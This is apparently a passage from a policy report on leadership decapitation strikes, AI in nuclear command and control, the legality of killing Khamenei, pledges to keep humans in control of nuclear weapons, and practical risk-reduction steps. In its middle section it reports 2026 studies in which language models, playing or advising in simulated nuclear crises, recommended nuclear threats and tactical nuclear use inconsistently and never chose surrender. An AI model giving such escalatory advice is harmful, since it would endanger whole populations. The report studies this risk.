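No nuclear-armed state has publicly said that it lets AI decide whether to launch, and seven of the nine have said in some form that humans will keep control. Governments reveal little about the rest of their command systems. Horowitz and colleagues list early warning and rapid missile retargeting among the tasks already partly automated by 2019. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has described Perimeter as improved and working, according to Lowther and McGiffin, but outsiders do not know what changed.

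The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* points out that promising to keep a human in charge of the final decision does not address other dangerous links between AI and nuclear command. A president may make the decision alone and still rely on software for the warning, the assessment of the enemy and the list of options.

Advice from software could prevent a war as well as cause one. In 1962, American aircraft and satellites photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a nuclear storage site and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis. O'Brien writes that during the crisis, American military leaders were planning to bomb and invade Cuba without this evidence that nuclear warheads were already there. He thinks software that found such connections quickly would be invaluable, so long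 as people still made the decision.

Large language models, the software behind chatbots, can also recommend what to do, and two studies from 2026 tested their choices in imaginary crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 76 scenarios in which a nuclear-armed state had to choose how far to escalate. The models chose from five options, ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 percent of its answers, but nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

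The answers were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. In 24 percent of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in one run and a non-nuclear option in another, which makes the models hard to rely on as advisers. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Some of that gap may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines.

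In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) found far more nuclear use. He had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose an action without seeing the other's choice. Tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, were used in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but a model deliberately chose it only once. The other two cases came from a rule that imitated accidents by sometimes replacing a player's choice with a more extreme one. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

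The two studies' results differ partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers and Payne counted whole games. Payne's games lasted 329 turns in total, so the two players together made about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). So even if advice is rarely dangerous on any one occasion, the risk can become large over a long crisis. The rest of the difference probably comes from the set-up, since Payne's players were trying to win and, in some scenarios, were told that their opportunity might not come again.

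His finding about deadlines is the most relevant to decapitation strikes. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and all of those with one. The deadline scenarios also differed in other ways, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. Still, a developer who tested such a model only in slow crises could badly misjudge how it would behave in a fast one. All three models are several releases old, and newer ones may behave differently.

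How much this matters depends on whether people question the advice. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within a few seconds. The cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The cadets changed their answers only slightly more than half as often as 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under. The cadets followed AI and human advice about equally often, but they followed advice nearly twice as often when they read that its source had been extensively tested.

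This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that future officers respond to evidence of reliability, not just to the label "AI". But the cadets also had less reason to change their minds because they were better at the task. During practice, they identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public. An officer who has to judge whether a missile attack is real has no such practice, since nobody has ever seen one.

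## What rules and practical steps would lower the risk?

Governments can lower the risk of a decapitation strike, or of a disastrous response to one, by agreeing on rules or taking practical steps of their own. The oldest rules concern whom a state may kill. In peacetime, a state that kills a foreign leader violates both the UN Charter's ban on the use of force and human rights law. In war, no general rule protects heads of state just because of their office.

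### When a leader is a lawful target

Once a war has begun, an attacker may target members of the armed forces at any time, but civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Just Security's *Was Targeting Ayatollah Khamenei and Other Iranian Leaders Lawful?* applies these rules to leaders. A civilian minister who approves particular strikes is taking a direct part, because the decision leads directly to military harm. A title alone does not make a leader a target, so the British king is not one merely because he is commander-in-chief of his country's forces.

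Ali Khamenei was supreme commander under Iran's constitution, and he reportedly ordered an attack on American forces in 2020. The article presents competing views on whether this made him a member of the armed forces or a civilian taking part in the fighting, but argues that he was probably a lawful target either way. It also argues that the American and Israeli attack on Iran clearly violated the UN Charter. Both can be true because separate bodies of law govern the decision to go to war and the way a war is fought.

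A surprise attack makes killing a civilian leader harder to justify, because the leader can hardly be taking part in fighting that has not started. Israel could answer that it and Iran had already been at war for years. The United States could not say the same, but it might argue that Khamenei would have been directing the war within minutes. An article in Just Security calls this argument novel but not unreasonable, and adds that an enemy could use it to justify a surprise strike on an American president or an Israeli prime minister.

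Israel said on 5 March that Khamenei was commander-in-chief of Iran's military and that killing him complied with the laws of war (Channels TV, *Israel Says Khamenei Killing Complied With Laws Of War*, 2026). In *Killing Khamenei* (2026), Usher, a former CIA officer, objects that this reasoning would make Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping lawful targets in any war involving their countries. Usher would count a political leader as a combatant only if the leader's real function is military command, and thinks Khamenei did not meet that test. Just Security's test is easier to meet because it treats a civilian leader who approves individual strikes as taking part in the fighting, and many presidents approve such strikes.

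Usher also argues that killing Ali Larijani was unlawful because he was in indirect talks with Washington. But the 1907 Hague rule that Usher cites protects an envoy who approaches the enemy under a white flag, not an official at home who negotiates through intermediaries. Israel's reported attack on an office of the Assembly of Experts on 3 March is harder to defend. An Israeli official said the aim was to stop the assembly from choosing a new supreme leader, and a Just Security article finds no clear basis for saying that clerics holding an election were taking part in the fighting.

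### The 1973 convention and the American ban

The UN's 1973 convention on crimes against internationally protected persons covers heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers, but only while they are abroad. Countries that join it must make it a crime to murder, kidnap or attack these officials, and must either prosecute suspects or extradite them. The convention would cover a plot like the alleged one to kill Volodymyr Zelenskyy at a Polish airport, but it did not protect Khamenei in Tehran because he was in his own country.

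The American ban on assassination is an executive order, not an act of Congress. President Gerald Ford issued the first version in 1976, after a Senate inquiry exposed CIA plots against Fidel Castro and other foreign leaders. Ronald Reagan's version, which is still in force, forbids anyone working for the government to "engage in, or conspire to engage in, assassination" or to participate indirectly.

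None of these orders defines assassination. Officials have relied since 1989 on an interpretation by an army lawyer, Hays Parks. Under it, an intelligence agency that kills a foreign official in peacetime commits assassination, but killing an enemy combatant in wartime is not assassination. Usher argues that the strike on Khamenei started the war whose laws are now used to excuse it. If so, the CIA may have taken part indirectly in an assassination when it told Israel where he was.

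The ban mainly stops officials from acting on their own. It does little to restrain a president, who can override the order at any time. Washington Monthly's *Amid War in Mideast, Lingering Questions Over Killing Iran's Leader* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former army lawyer, who asks what law would constrain a president who ordered such a killing.

### Has the norm weakened?

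In Verfassungsblog's *Is the International Norm Against Assassination Dead?*, Sophie Duroy and Luca Trenta describe Khamenei's death as the first time either the United States or Israel had directly killed a sitting head of state. They see the killing as a new stage in the norm's erosion and say that neither government offered a credible legal basis for it. A reply a week later, Verfassungsblog's *Killing Khamenei* (2026), disputes their claim that he died outside an armed conflict but agrees that the killing sets a worrying precedent.

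The norm against killing national leaders was already weak in wartime. American forces tried to kill Saddam Hussein in 1991 and 2003. But in 1990 the US Air Force's chief of staff lost his job after saying publicly that Saddam should be the focus of the air campaign. In 2026 Israel openly defended the killing of a head of state, and its defence minister announced that the army could kill any senior Iranian official without further approval. Governments have become much less embarrassed about such killings, even if they were always willing to attempt them.

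Governments still find it somewhat embarrassing to kill a head of state. Marco Rubio reportedly denied that the United States had targeted Khamenei, which would be pointless if nobody objected to such killings.

Cheap drones could strengthen that bargain by giving weaker states a way to retaliate. Medish and McCleary warned in *Assassination Season Is Open* (2010) that drones and other new weapons were making revenge easier, and that democratic leaders were poorly protected against it. But an armed group that expects its enemies to hunt its leaders anyway has little reason to join the bargain.

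### Promises to keep humans in nuclear decisions

Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons address a different danger, that software will start a war after a real or imagined decapitation strike. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers the final decision but not the warnings and advice that lead to it. Britain and France also promise human involvement in every action critical to informing or carrying out such a decision.

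The United States made the same promise with them in 2022. In 2024, Congress declared it American policy that AI must not compromise the principle that humans carry out a president's nuclear orders. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) also quotes the statement in a May 2026 Russian report that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role". That statement would be true of Perimeter with a crew, and arguably even of a version that needed no human after someone switched it on.

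The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), resolution 80/23, demands human control over nuclear command systems and urges nuclear states to publish policies that rule out launch decisions by software. It passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but is not binding.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution. The United States, Britain, France, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that the United States, Britain and France objected because the text left out AI's possible benefits. Russia wanted the nuclear states to discuss the matter among themselves first. So a state that voted against the resolution did not necessarily oppose human control.

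Efforts in 2026 achieved little more. At the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), proposals on human control initially had unusually broad support, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). InDepthNews reports that only Russia opposed the wording in earlier drafts and that the final draft left it out. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) explain in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, mainly because of a dispute over a sentence about Iran. The wording on AI would therefore not have been adopted even if it had stayed in the final draft.

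On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for keeping those weapons under human control. The nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

Separate UN talks deal with autonomous weapons, such as drones that choose their own targets. In November 2026 they produced only an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press article *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The talks require consensus, so any country can block a stronger text. Even a strict ban on autonomous weapons would leave leaders exposed to drones with terminal guidance, because a person picks the target for those drones.

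### Could anyone check, and would cheats gain?

Nobody outside a government can currently verify that humans control its nuclear weapons. More than forty years after the Soviet Perimeter system went on duty, outsiders still disagree about how it works. Inspectors would need to see how orders travel and who can give them, and an enemy would want the same information to plan a decapitation strike.

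Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, thinks a promise to keep a "human in the loop" is necessary but not enough. He wants AI used for early warning to be physically disconnected from launch systems. That separation is easier to define than "human control", and engineers could at least check it for their own government. He also wants nuclear states to report regularly to a group of experts, though the reports would still depend on trust.

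Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg argue in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Journal of Policy & Strategy* (2026) that AI arms control would be a disastrous mistake. They argue that AI is harder to verify than missiles, which inspectors can count, because the same model can write a legal brief or help with a cyberattack. They expect American courts and officials to enforce a treaty while China ignores it, and they cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of later agreements. They also think China is behind in AI and would gain from any rule that slows the United States. They would rather deny China and its partners advanced chips and the equipment to make them.

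American diplomats similarly objected in 2025 that a broader UN resolution on military AI risked "creating a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

Dodge and Hochberg have a strong case against limits on AI in general, and probably against limits on drone software, which an army could change overnight. Their argument is much weaker against a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches. Such a promise does not slow AI research, and a country that keeps it still has its submarines and missiles. A rival that secretly automated its launch system would gain little deterrence, because other countries would not know about the system, and it would take on the risk of false alarms. A government therefore has good reason to keep humans in charge even if it expects others to cheat.

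The proposed alternative, export controls on the most advanced AI chips, would also do little about cheap drones. The controls may slow the training of large models, but a small drone can follow a target with far simpler hardware.

### What each practical step would do

Governments can take many useful steps without a treaty, though each has a cost.

| Step | Danger it reduces | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
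| Successors who gain launch authority only if the leader dies or cannot act | Nobody can give a lawful order | Confusion over whether the leader is dead |
| Keeping officials apart | One attack kills several of them | Slower decisions and more links to protect |
| Hotlines and time to investigate | Retaliation for an accident, or against the wrong country | The other side may lie or not answer |
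| Sparing nuclear command posts and warning radars | A state fires because it thinks an enemy is blinding it | Armies give up useful targets |
| Clear legal authority to stop drones at home | A drone reaches the leader | Jamming and falling wreckage endanger civilians |
| Controls on drone parts | Mass production of long-range drones | Little effect on small drones |

Keeping officials apart is the cheapest way to avoid losing a whole government at once. A rule against the leader and likely successors meeting in one place would have limited Iran's losses on 28 February. However, calls between separate sites can reveal where officials are.

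Hotlines help with accidents and attacks by third parties. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours, so in 1963 the two governments set up a direct link. It carries text, and duty officers staff it, so leaders can use it without revealing where they are. In 1971 they promised to tell each other at once about signs of interference with their missile warning systems. They could extend that promise to cover unexplained drones near command posts.

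Time to investigate matters even more when a drone has killed someone. In the earlier invented case, investigators who had examined the wreckage still saw a 54 percent chance that state A, which was innocent, was responsible. Suppose they then find a purchase record that is five times as likely if state B was responsible. The odds of A against B become 0.7 to 3, and the chance that A did it falls to 19 percent. A government that had retaliated before finding the record would probably have attacked the wrong country.

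Kimball wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, which would give them more time to decide how to respond. That is easier for countries with submarines at sea than for North Korea, whose weapons may be destroyed if it waits too long.

A promise not to attack nuclear command systems is much easier to check than a promise about software, because other countries can see a wrecked radar. India and Pakistan have a partial model. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every January. Listing secret command posts would be unwise, but a similar agreement could list large warning radars, whose locations are already widely known. A state at war with a nuclear power may still refuse to make such a promise, as Ukraine might if it believed a radar was helping Russia attack it.

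American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a police officer who shoots one down without specific authority may be committing a crime. In December 2025 Congress gave trained state and local police the power to stop dangerous drones, which only federal agencies had held before. This should help at rallies, where a small drone may arrive in about a minute. Police still need sensors, and buying enough of them is the more expensive part.

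Controls on drone parts work best against large, long-range drones. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of 35 countries that coordinate their export rules, covers complete drones with a range of at least 300 km. That includes a Shahed but not an FPV drone, whose camera, motors and battery are ordinary consumer goods. A factory that needs thousands of engines is also easier to obstruct than a plotter who needs one drone. Sales records could still help investigators trace wreckage, so controls may be more useful for identifying attackers than for preventing attacks.

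### Launch authority and the threat to Kim

The sharpest conflict is between deterring decapitation and preventing unauthorised use. In the earlier example, which used invented odds, each person has a 50 percent chance of surviving an attack and a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly ordering a launch. Giving four people launch authority at once means a 94 percent chance that at least one can retaliate, but it raises the chance of a wrongful launch to about 0.4 percent.

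Suppose instead that only the leader holds authority, with three successors in line, and that a handover works 80 percent of the time. The chance that someone can retaliate is then 85 percent (0.5 + 0.44 × 0.8). The chance of a wrongful launch stays close to 0.1 percent, though it would be slightly higher in practice because a successor might wrongly believe that the leader was dead. For most countries, avoiding a fourfold increase in the risk of a wrongful launch seems worth giving up nine percentage points of assured retaliation. Practising the handover would narrow that gap without giving anyone else authority in advance.

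Kim Jong Un may judge this differently, because he fears both a surprise attack and his own officers. If Seoul dropped its threat to kill him, he might be less inclined to delegate launch authority, but Seoul would lose what it regards as one of its main ways of deterring him.
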